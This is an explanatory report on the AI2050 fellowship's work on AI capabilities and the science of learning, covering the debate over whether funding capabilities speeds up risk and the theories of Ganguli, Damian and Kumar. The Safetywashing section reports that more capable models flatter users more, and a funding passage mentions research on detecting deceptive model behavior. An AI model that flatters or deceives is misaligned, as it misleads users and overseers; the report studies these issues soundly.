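# Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellows' research on fundamental AI capabilities and the science of learning

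## The fellowship program, its capabilities heading and its safety work

AI2050 is a fellowship program for researchers who work on open problems in artificial intelligence. It belongs to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded in 2024. Schmidt Futures, an earlier organization of the Schmidts, launched the program in February 2022. Eric Schmidt co-chairs it with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The Schmidts have committed $125 million to it over five years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024).

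Schmidt and Manyika asked every fellow to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has greatly benefited society, and to say which problems people solved to get there. AI2050 looks for bold projects, often across disciplines, that are hard to fund elsewhere, and it publishes the work it supports. It chooses fellows from closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply.

Senior fellowships go to established leaders in a field, and early career fellowships go to postdoctoral researchers and academics without tenure. According to AI2050's *Fellows Community*, the program usually makes five senior and fifteen early career awards a year, though recent cohorts have been larger. Early career fellows in the 2023 cohort could receive up to $300,000 each over two years; fellowships now run for three. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences named 28 fellows, seven of them senior, and set aside more than $18 million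 for them. That brought the total to 99 fellows in four cohorts, by American Bazaar's count. On October 1, 2026, it named another 28, six senior and 22 early career. According to Kohlhaas (2026), in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, they will share up to $16 million over three years and may receive extra money for collaborations and computing.

### The list of hard problems

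AI2050 guides its spending with a working list of ten "hard problems" and files each fellow's project under one of them. The current version of the list dates from June 2023. In *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, Manyika uses "solve" broadly to include both dramatic advances and enough progress to stay well ahead of a difficulty as AI changes.

Hard problem 1 is to overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI that block further breakthroughs, including artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). Manyika's examples include generalizability, causal reasoning, "higher/meta-level cognition", systems of interacting agents, producing new knowledge and scientific conjectures, new computer architectures, and better use of resources.

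Hard problem 2 concerns faults that could cause harm or damage public trust in AI, especially where the stakes are high. These include bias, toxic or false output, poor reliability, weak security and decisions that nobody can explain. Hard problem 3 concerns keeping control of increasingly powerful systems and aligning them with people. Its examples include badly specified or drifting goals, systems that rewrite themselves, and cooperation between humans and machines.

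Manyika put all three under one heading, "Capabilities", where he calls for "more capable and more general AI" that is also useful, safe and trusted by the public. Safety is therefore one of the aims of capabilities work in his list. The other seven problems concern applications, economics, access, responsible use, rivalry between countries, governance and the meaning of human life alongside AI.

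On the pages of its 2025 fellows, AI2050 also uses "Capabilities" more narrowly, as a short label for hard problem 1 alone. Next to it is the label "Assurance", which appears to stand for hard problem 2. That reading fits *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research behind the list, which summarizes the first three problems as developing general capabilities, "assuring the performance of AI systems", and aligning the systems' goals with human goals.

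Leech and colleagues begin their account of problem 1 by noting that much of AI's recent progress came from scale. Between 2010 and 2020, the computation used for the most capable systems grew by ten orders of magnitude. They found the resulting models impressive but unreliable and inscrutable, and most could not keep learning new things without losing what they had already learned. Their review covers work only through January 2023, and they expected many of its specific claims about AI's limits to be out of date within a year or two. The list of problems is hardly newer, so although it is a fair guide to how AI2050 sorts its projects, it is a poor guide to what AI cannot do today.

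### What happens when a model learns

The fellows who study learning work mostly with neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train the network, the developer runs examples through it and measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, which gives the training error, or loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower this error. At each step, a computer works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L(θ) is the training error and η is the step size.

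Generalization is how well a trained model does on cases that were not in its training data, and researchers usually measure it on examples they held back. A low training error does not guarantee it, since a network could in principle memorize its examples and fail on everything else. Generalization is puzzling in large networks because very many settings of their parameters can fit the same training data equally well and still make different predictions on new cases. The training error alone cannot explain why the setting that training reaches should generalize well. Leech and colleagues recount that for decades researchers misapplied statistical theory to this problem, concluding that big networks were bound to overfit, or learn the accidents of their data, and so kept to small ones.

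A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Developers often follow this training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, receives a reward for good ones, and becomes more likely to produce similar answers. This method requires a way to score the answers, but doesn't require anyone to write an ideal one.

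### Where the labels fail

Generalization is relevant to both capability and safety, since a model that handles unfamiliar cases well is more useful and less likely to go wrong. AI2050's research categories don't cleanly separate the two.

Surya Ganguli, a physicist and neuroscientist at Stanford, is a 2025 senior fellow who builds mathematical theories of how generative models create, reason and learn. AI2050 lists his project under Capabilities, but also describes it as a foundation for "explainable and trustworthy AI" and hopes for systems that are more reliable and more aligned with people (*Surya Ganguli*). Manyika's list includes explainability and reliability under problem 2 and alignment under problem 3.

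Surbhi Goel of the University of Pennsylvania is also a theorist. Her project asks why conversational AI systems fail, how to predict the failures, and how a system could use the warning signs to avoid risky decisions. AI2050's *Surbhi Goel* lists this project under Assurance. Goel starts from failure, whereas Ganguli starts from success, but a good theory of either ought to help explain the other.

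Simon Du of the University of Washington is working on AI that can cooperate with people it has not met before. AI2050's *Simon Du* places this work under safety and control, where the list mentions human-machine cooperation. It could equally be called a generalization problem in which the unfamiliar case is a person. Antonio Orvieto of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is listed under hard problem 1. AI2050's *Antonio Orvieto* describes his project as developing neural networks that would help biologists discover knowledge in genetic data. The project would fit at least as well under hard problem 4, which covers AI for health and the life sciences.

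The newest cohort is similarly mixed. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, it includes Bernhard Schölkopf, who plans to develop AI systems that learn about causes by acting and experimenting, and Francis Bach, who will design an outside audit of whether an AI system has enough evidence to act. *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) also lists the mathematician Alex Damian, whose project is on training models effectively. One has to look at the research to tell whether a project would make AI stronger, safer or both, because its label is a poor guide.

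Fellows' pages mix plans with past achievements, which makes it hard to tell what to credit to the fellowship. Du's biography lists the first proof that gradient descent can bring a deep network to the lowest possible training error, a notable result about learning that predates his fellowship. The award is meant to fund work on cooperation with unfamiliar people, and the description of that work gives its purpose but no findings yet.

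A paper therefore counts as supported by the fellowship only if its acknowledgements name AI2050 or Schmidt Sciences as a funder. Publication after the fellowship began is not enough, since academics usually have several funders at once. Project descriptions count as aims, and results from before the award count as earlier work.

### Schmidt Sciences' grants for safety

Schmidt Sciences also funds AI safety research outside the fellowship. On February 11, 2025, it announced 27 projects under a new $10 million AI Safety Science program. The projects aim to develop better ways of testing large language models. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), the program is needed because existing safety benchmarks are limited, money is short, and university researchers lack the resources to contribute. The Center for AI Safety,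 a nonprofit, offered computing power, and OpenAI offered access to its models.

Later that year Schmidt Sciences joined the backers of the Alignment Project, an international fund that began in July 2025 with over £15 million. Total support from all its backers, including governments and AI companies, had reached £27 million by the time the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants.

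For 2026, Schmidt Sciences issued a call for proposals named Science of Trustworthy AI. It offered one- to three-year grants in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to more than $5 million. Proposals were due on May 17, with decisions to follow in the summer. A separate pilot program on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and correcting deceptive behavior, according to Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals*.

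These calls differ from AI2050 in size, eligibility and review criteria. Research teams can apply, and reviewers ask whether there is a plausible argument that the work would reduce risks from the most advanced systems. Hard problem 1 has no such requirement. The heading above it mentions safety, but a project can fit the problem by making AI more powerful.

### Does paying for capabilities speed up the risk?

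That gap is where the main objection to the program comes in. If more powerful AI is more dangerous, a philanthropy that worries about the danger seems to be working against itself when it pays for the power. One of AI2050's own fellows has done a good deal to develop the underlying argument. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, joined the early career fellows in the 2023 cohort. The year before that cohort, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, had argued that safety research should try to avoid advancing general capabilities. (By the rule above this is earlier work. Its acknowledgements name the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy as funders.)

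They begin by observing that intelligence can make a model safer or more dangerous. A smarter model avoids more accidents, but it is also better at causing harm if someone misdirects it or if it has bad goals. A researcher can improve a measure of safety while leaving general ability unchanged, or by building a model that is better at everything. In the second case the researcher has produced what they call a "capabilities externality", and it is unclear without further analysis whether the world is safer. They therefore want safety researchers to report the effect on both the safety goal and some proxy for general ability, such as accuracy at classifying images. Their example is anomaly detection, which is a model's ability to detect that an input is unlike anything it has seen. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it with hardly any change in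 accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that many neglected safety problems can be studied without more capable models. For the problems that do require them, they say, safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities, which are "obviously not neglected".

This advice applies to AI2050 less than it first seems, because it is meant for safety researchers, and Hendrycks and Mazeika explicitly reject a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. They expect other researchers to go on advancing capabilities and think that humanity will eventually need the results. They also list capability advances that helped safety, such as pretraining (first training a network on a large, general body of data), which made models more robust as well as more accurate. Their argument does rule out counting a capabilities project as safety work merely because better models make fewer mistakes.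 The remark about neglect is harder to dismiss, because AI2050 exists to fund what others will not. A defender of the program has to argue that the *science* of learning is neglected even though building stronger models is not.

Two years later, Hendrycks and a larger group tested this worry with data in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They then found the weighted combination of those scores that varied most across the models (the first principal component). It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They arranged a range of safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer behavior, then computed how closely each benchmark's ranking of the models agreed with the ranking by capabilities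 score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on overseeing AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
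| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the general-ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four rows are about as closely tied to general ability as one ability test is to another. A developer can raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the title calls "safetywashing". The correlation also depends heavily on the measure chosen. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that one standard measure of it, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and another at only 20.1%.

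The bottom two rows support the objection. Among these models, the more capable ones flattered their users more. The pattern was almost as strong in models that had not yet had any chat training (−65.6%), so chat training cannot be the whole explanation. But these are correlations across models from 2024 and earlier, and they do not show that capability causes flattery. The experiment also did not examine any research into how networks learn. It shows that more capable models are not automatically safer, which is a much weaker claim than that capabilities research makes safety worse.

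More recent versions of the objection are about time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when rivals hurry, researchers have less time at each level of capability to learn how to make systems safe before stronger ones arrive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that when AI speeds up research, safety may gain less than capabilities do, because safety progress is harder to measure. Safety work also competes for computing power, which, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes, a laboratory could otherwise use to serve customers or build a stronger model.

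All of this concerns companies and governments at the frontier, and AI2050 is tiny by comparison. Its $125 million budget comes to $25 million a year. Leech and colleagues put worldwide private investment in AI at about $96 billion in 2023, which is about 3,800 times the program's annual budget. If the fellowship speeds anything up, it will be through ideas, and academic ideas do reach industry. Orvieto designed a network architecture known as the LRU before the fellowship, and Google based some versions of its Gemma language models on it, according to AI2050. The small budget is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it does not answer the objection.

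*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences' safety agenda, states that "Frontier AI development resembles alchemy more than a mature science", because developers add data and computation, train for longer and hope for the best. It distinguishes two ways in which training can produce a model that does the wrong thing. First, the stated objective may fail to capture what people wanted. Second, the objective may be sound, but many different solutions satisfy it on the training data, and the model settles on one that misbehaves when conditions change. The second is a problem of generalization. Schmidt Sciences therefore lists among its safety priorities the question of why models converge on particular solutions among the many that fit the data, and how architecture, data and the course of training influence the choice. A theorist could propose much the same question under the fellowship's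 Capabilities heading.

This reply seems right about the subject matter. Without knowing why a network generalizes as it does, people cannot say with much confidence when it will stop. But the reply does not show that this knowledge will be used to predict such failures first. Someone who understands which training choices lead to good solutions can also train a stronger model for less money. Even work that is purely about safety can advance capabilities to some degree. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that unsolved alignment may itself hold capabilities back, since people cannot make good use of systems they do not control.

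Each side of the disagreement therefore needs evidence about particular results. A critic of the program would need to show that developers of powerful models adopted a fellow's finding, and that it brought new abilities noticeably sooner than the rest of the field would have, without a matching gain in safety. A defender would need a theory that predicts, before any test, how a model will behave in conditions unlike its training, and a developer who used the prediction to prevent a failure. Explaining afterward why a small network succeeded would not be enough. If the claim is that the theory makes models safer, the fair comparison is between two models of about equal general ability, one of which fails less, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed for safety research.

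## How networks learn and generalize: the theories of Surya Ganguli and Alex Damian

Surya Ganguli and Alex Damian both try to predict in numbers what a neural network will do. Ganguli and Mason Kamb have a formula for the images certain trained networks generate, and Damian and his coauthors have an equation for the path a network's parameters follow during training. Both results predate their AI2050 fellowships. Ganguli's appeared in December 2024, eleven months before Schmidt Sciences named him a senior fellow, and Damian's in October 2024, two years before his early career award. The acknowledgments in Ganguli's paper mention a Schmidt Sciences Polymath Award, which is separate from AI2050.

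### Ganguli: where new images come from

Ganguli's AI2050 project studies how image generators and large language models recombine learned patterns into new ideas. The theory he had already published is about images. According to AI2050, his group is also exploring new approaches to reasoning, including how models might "recursively improve themselves through interaction and feedback". This is in slight tension with the program's list of hard problems, which includes systems that rewrite themselves as a difficulty in keeping control of AI.

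In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) study diffusion models, which are neural networks that turn random noise into images. Developers add noise to real images, at strengths from a trace to total static, and train the network to estimate the score, the direction in which a small change would make a noisy image more probable. To generate an image, a computer starts with static, changes it slightly in the direction the network gives, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until the image is clean.

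Suppose the network learned the score perfectly. At a given noise level, a training image φ has become √a·φ plus random noise of variance 1 − a, where a falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure static. For a noisy image x, the ideal score is

s(x) = [1/(1 − a)] × Σᵢ Wᵢ(x)(√a·φᵢ − x)

The sum is over all the training images, and Wᵢ(x) is the probability that x began as image i. Each training image pulls x toward itself, and the pull is stronger for images that x is more likely to have begun as.

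As x gets closer to one training image, the probability that it began as that image rises, which strengthens the pull. A one-pixel example shows how quickly this probability can rise. Suppose the training set contains one white image (+1) and one black image (−1), and the noisy pixel has a value of 0.2. The probability that it began white is about 64% at a = 0.5 and about 98% at a = 0.9, when most of the noise is gone. Generation therefore ends on an exact training image, so a perfectly trained diffusion model only reproduces its training data. Researchers already knew this. Kamb and Ganguli argue that anything original in the output must therefore come from the network's failure to reach its objective, and they wanted to know what kind of failure produces sensible pictures.

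Their answer applies to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The output at each pixel therefore depends only on nearby pixels (locality), and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate of the score that a network with these two limits could make. It has the same form as the ideal formula, but with small patches in place of whole images. Each pixel moves toward the central pixels of the training patches that most resemble its surroundings, so different parts of the picture can draw on different training images.

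With ten training images, the ideal formula can return only those ten. If each image is cut into quarters, locality lets each quarter of a new image come from the same position in any of the ten, which allows up to 10⁴ = 10,000 mosaics. Adding equivariance lets any of the 40 quarters go in any of the four places, which raises the maximum to 40⁴, or 2.56 million. Equivariance without locality adds little, because the network could then only reproduce whole training images in shifted positions.

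Real patches overlap, so most combinations would not fit together. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if generation settles on a final image, every pixel in it equals the central pixel of whichever training patch its surroundings match best. Their simplest case uses two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of three by three pixels. The formula then allows any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority color of the three-by-three patch centered on it.

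To test the formula, they trained two kinds of convolutional network, the ResNet and the U-Net, on four standard sets of small images. They gave the formula and each trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The table shows the median r², the share of the variation in the network's image that the formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Content | ResNet | U-Net |
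|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small color photographs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | Faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for the best network on each dataset, from 0.94 to 0.96. The U-Net's score for faces comes from a version of the formula without equivariance, in which patches keep their original positions. Eyes and mouths are in much the same place in every CelebA picture, and a U-Net can use the whole image to determine a pixel's position, whereas the output of the paper's ResNet at any pixel depends on at most a 17-by-17 block of a 32-by-32 image.

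Position also matters in the other datasets, because a network can detect the image's border. Software usually surrounds an image with zeros, which a network can use to tell an edge from the middle. When Kamb and Ganguli joined the opposite edges of the image instead, the digits looked more like texture, both in the trained network's output and in the formula's. This is good evidence for the theory, because it correctly predicted the effect of changing the border. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had identified locality as a constraint on these networks in 2023, but had not tried to predict particular images.

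Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST sometimes produced trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula made the same mistakes when it started from the same noise. Late in generation, each pixel's output depends on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so one side of a garment forms without information about how many legs the rest of it has.

A theory that predicts a model's individual failures provides only part of what a defender of capabilities research would have to show. The prediction requires the trained network, because Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size from it at each stage of generation. A person could also find the extra legs by looking at the pictures. Finally, the test used ordinary starting noise, so it doesn't show how the network would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

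Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. The formula's median r² fell to 0.77 on 100 images from a ready-made U-Net of this kind trained on CIFAR-10. The ideal formula, which can only return training images, scored 0.48 on the same test. The mosaic theory clearly still explains something here, but its score should not be judged against a baseline of zero. In the largest group of cases, the network seemed to form a recognizable object out of the formula's incoherent mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative theory of how attention does this to future work.

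### Damian: why training does not blow up

The mosaic theory describes what a trained network computes, but not how gradient descent trained it to do so. Damian's fellowship project is on training, and on his website he states a broader goal, a theory of training that is "predictive, and ultimately prescriptive". A basic obstacle to such a theory is that training works at step sizes where the textbook analysis no longer holds. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*.

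The textbook limit can be derived from a training error that depends on a single parameter x, with L(x) = ½Sx². The minimum is at x = 0, and S is the curvature, which determines how steeply the error rises on either side. The slope at x is Sx, so a gradient descent step of size η replaces x with x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x. Once S exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηS is below −1, and each step moves x to the other side of the minimum and farther from it.

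With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x overshoots the minimum but still closes in on it. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x goes from 1 to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and keeps moving farther from the minimum.

A real network has many parameters, and its curvature differs by direction. The largest curvature is called the sharpness. Cohen and coworkers found in 2021 that the sharpness does not stay below 2/η, even in successful training, where one would expect it to. In a typical run with η = 0.01, the sharpness of an image network rose until it reached the limit of 200 at about step 2,900. The parameters then began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, and the training error went up. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings died down. Similar cycles followed for the rest of training, while the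 error fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained this recovery in 2023. Unlike the valley in the textbook example, a network's valley has curvature that varies from place to place. A simple example is L(x, y) = ½yx², where the second parameter, y, is the curvature in the x direction. Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηy, as before, but each step also lowers y by ½ηx², because the slope in the y direction is ½x². Swings to either side therefore reduce the curvature, and larger swings reduce it more. Starting from x = 1 and y = 25 with η = 0.1, the swings grow to about 9.2 by the seventh step. By then y has dropped to 16.7, below the limit of 20, and two steps later the swing is down to 1.5.

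The same effect appears in a network when one expands the gradient around the midpoint w of the swings. For a displacement x in the sharpest direction u,

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The term xSu changes sign with x and drives the swinging. The term ½x²∇S(w) keeps its sign, so every step against the gradient also pushes the sharpness down. Nothing pushes it back up in the toy example, but in a network, reducing the training error tends to raise it again, and the two pressures hold it near 2/η. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody has explained the upward pressure, so the theory explains why training stays at the edge but not why it goes there.

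Predicting each swing is very hard, since several directions often reach the limit together and interact chaotically. Cohen and colleagues averaged the swings out instead. Over time x averages to zero, while x² averages to some positive amount σ². The averaged path, which they call the central flow, then follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

When one direction is at the limit and training would otherwise raise the sharpness, only σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖² keeps the sharpness at 2/η (the angle brackets are a dot product). The parameters then move downhill, minus any part of that motion that would raise the sharpness. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to ordinary gradient descent in continuous time. A more general version handles any number of directions at once.

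The error along the central flow therefore never rises, even while the actual error jumps up and down, so the flow makes it possible to see steady progress that is hard to see in the raw numbers. The step size η also restricts where training can go, in addition to setting its speed. Doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the highest allowed sharpness from 200 to 100.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the central flow comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested it on six kinds of small network. Three were image networks trained to classify part of CIFAR-10, and three were sequence networks trained to sort, including a Transformer (the design behind most large language models). Across a range of settings, the central flow stayed close to the real parameters, while the path without the sharpness term drifted away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed error curve and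 the average size of the swings, though individual swings look erratic. It was less accurate at large step sizes and after big spikes in the error. Some of these problems were more common with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for language models, than with squared error.

Cohen and colleagues extended the method to RMSProp, a simplified form of the widely used training algorithm Adam. RMSProp adjusts its step sizes during training, taking smaller steps when recent gradients are large. In a version with one step size for the whole network, growing swings enlarge the gradients, which shrinks the steps until their average size equals 2/S, the largest stable size at that point. The swings also steer training toward flatter regions, where larger steps are possible. When the researchers removed this steering from the equation, training became slower in the long run.

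Cohen and colleagues suggest that central flows might help people invent new optimizers, which is the clearest use of this work for capabilities. For now, the method is a tool for analysis. Calculating the flow takes a lot of computation, and it covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, whereas practical training uses a small random batch. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to hold for larger networks because researchers have observed the edge of stability there too. That seems a fair guess, but the averaged equation could be less accurate for larger networks even if they train at the edge of stability.

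Other researchers have since worked on the weak points of the central flow. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives it as a limit of gradient descent when the error is the sum of a main part and a very small one. In this setting, the swings are fast, the self-correction is slower, and the central flow is the slow drift along the minima of the main part. This derivation is more systematic than the original but still not a rigorous proof. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the size of the swings its own equation, so that it lags behind the sharpness as it does in real training. This reproduces the cycles that the central flow averages away. It also reveals a small error in the central flow, which holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η once several directions reach the limit, while the real sharpness settles somewhat above that value.

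### What the theories explain about generalization

Kamb and Ganguli partly explain how small convolutional image generators generalize. Locality keeps the network from memorizing its training images, and their theory can calculate what the network does instead. But a new image can still be wrong, such as one of trousers with three legs, and the theory has no measure of which mosaics are good pictures.

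A deeper gap in the theory is that Kamb and Ganguli measure the patch size rather than explain it. A ResNet's design forces it to work locally, but a U-Net's output at a pixel can depend on the entire image. The trained U-Net still relied on small patches late in generation. Why training settled on a local solution, when a memorizing one would have fitted the objective better, is close to the basic puzzle of generalization.

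The central flow doesn't explain why networks generalize either. It rules out solutions whose sharpness is above 2/η, but it does not show that the remaining ones do better on new data. Cohen and colleagues deliberately left generalization aside. They note that some networks need large step sizes to generalize well, and that the best results usually also require small random batches, which their theory does not yet cover. Damian has studied generalization more directly in other work on what simple models learn from synthetic data and how many examples they need. Those models are much less like the networks used in practice than the six in the central flow experiments.

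Neither theory yet covers large language models. Cohen and colleagues tested a Transformer only on a sorting task, and the mosaic formula relies on nearby pixels carrying most of the information. In text, the meaning of a sentence may depend on a word several pages back. Ganguli's fellowship project is meant to extend this kind of theory to language models, which rely heavily on attention, the component his image formula handles worst.

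## Reasoning: Aviral Kumar's reinforcement learning and Josh Tenenbaum's probabilistic programs

Aviral Kumar and Josh Tenenbaum both want AI systems to reason better. Kumar trains language models to make good use of a long stretch of written reasoning. Tenenbaum's group instead has a language model write a small program that describes the situation, then uses a standard algorithm to work out what the program implies.

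### Kumar: rewarding progress

Kumar, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became an early career fellow in 2024, and his project falls under hard problem 1. He wants to train models on how to arrive at a correct response, which he calls "algorithm learning", whereas developers usually train them on the correct response itself. According to *Aviral Kumar* (Schmidt Sciences), the resulting models should think more, propose hypotheses, seek information and say when they are uncertain.

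Kumar already had evidence that imitation is a poor way to teach reasoning. In *Some Perspectives on Reinforcement Learning Research*, an overview of his lab's early work, he reports that one reinforcement learning method needed about an eighth as many problems as imitation to reach a similar error rate.

For a mathematics problem, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model answers each question several times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight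 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

A reward at the end treats the whole chain of reasoning as one unit. If a chain contains one good idea, three pointless detours and the right answer, training reinforces the detours as much as the idea. It also penalizes a chain that nearly reached the answer as heavily as one that was never close. Training therefore does little to encourage brief reasoning on easy problems or steady progress on hard ones.

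In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a paper from Kumar's lab, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this fault in an existing model. (Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question.) They took a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and split its reasoning into "episodes" at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Then they stopped the reasoning at various points and made the model give its best answer so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on in chains of 6 to 10 episodes, but in chains of 41 to 45 it did not rise and sometimes fell. Long chains tend to come from hard problems, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because stopping earlier and taking a majority vote among several answers worked better.

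Let Jⱼ be the model's chance of answering correctly if it has to stop after episode j, and Jⱼ* the best chance that any model trained from the same starting point could have by then. The sum of the gaps Jⱼ* − Jⱼ over all the episodes is the cumulative regret, and it is small when the model gets close to the answer quickly. Nobody knows Jⱼ*, so Qu and colleagues reward something they can measure, the progress made in each episode:

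progress of episode j = Jⱼ − Jⱼ₋₁

If the model would have answered correctly 30% of the time before an episode and 50% of the time after it, the episode's bonus is 0.2. If the next episode lowers that to 40%, its bonus is −0.1. An episode can have a positive bonus without containing a right answer, for example by ruling out a bad approach.

The reinforcement learning version of their method cuts a reasoning chain at a random point and has the model continue from there several times. Half of the continuations answer immediately and half reason further first. All of them are scored together, so training reinforces further reasoning only if it does better than answering immediately.

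Qu and colleagues tried this on two 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already learned to reason, and compared it with GRPO on the same training problems. The first model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 54.5% to 55.0% with GRPO and to 55.9% with the progress bonus. The second model's average rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with GRPO and to 47.1% with the bonus. The two- to threefold relative gain reported in the paper's abstract compares these improvements, but the final scores were only about one percentage point higher with the bonus than with GRPO. Penalizing length instead lowered the first model's average to 50.8%.

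The savings in computation are more impressive. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high school students, the second model matched its original accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens. The saving was smaller compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. The method also needs more computation during training, and Qu and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal total computation. They acknowledge funding from the US Office of Naval Research but not from AI2050, so this is not a supported paper.

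### Reasoning for longer than in training

The next step was a supported paper, *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the fact that a model trained on reasoning chains up to a certain length does badly beyond that length, either stopping too early or rambling and repeating itself. Training on much longer chains takes a lot of compute and is unstable.

They get around this by limiting the length of each chain. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of a paragraph or two, and then starts again with only the problem and the summary. Twelve rounds allow 192,000 tokens of reasoning, although each round is no longer than those in training. The method depends on models being better at using a summary of an earlier attempt than at solving the problem from scratch. When Wu and colleagues had a language model classify what happened after each summary,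 the most common behavior was checking the earlier result, followed by trying a different approach.

During training, the model runs three rounds and earns a reward for each correct answer it reaches from a summary. Wu and colleagues also store the summaries, so that later training can start from an attempt that is already far along without repeating its earlier rounds. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics only. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a competition organized by Harvard and MIT students (HMMT), olympiad-level problems with short answers, and problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

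| Training | Reasoning | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | One chain | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | One chain | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| None added | With summaries | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | With summaries | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Reasoning Cache | With summaries | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

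Much of the gain comes from the summaries themselves. On HMMT, they added 17 points without any training, and the new training added about ten more. Wu and colleagues conclude that their training develops strategies that carry over to science better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, but when both models use summaries, they differ by only 0.6 points on the science problems. It is much less clear that the new training carries over to other subjects than that the procedure does.

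Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, applied the method to mathematical proofs, where there is no final answer to look up. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, with up to seven points for intermediate steps, and a smaller model graded every proof during training. (AI2050 is not among the funders they acknowledge.)

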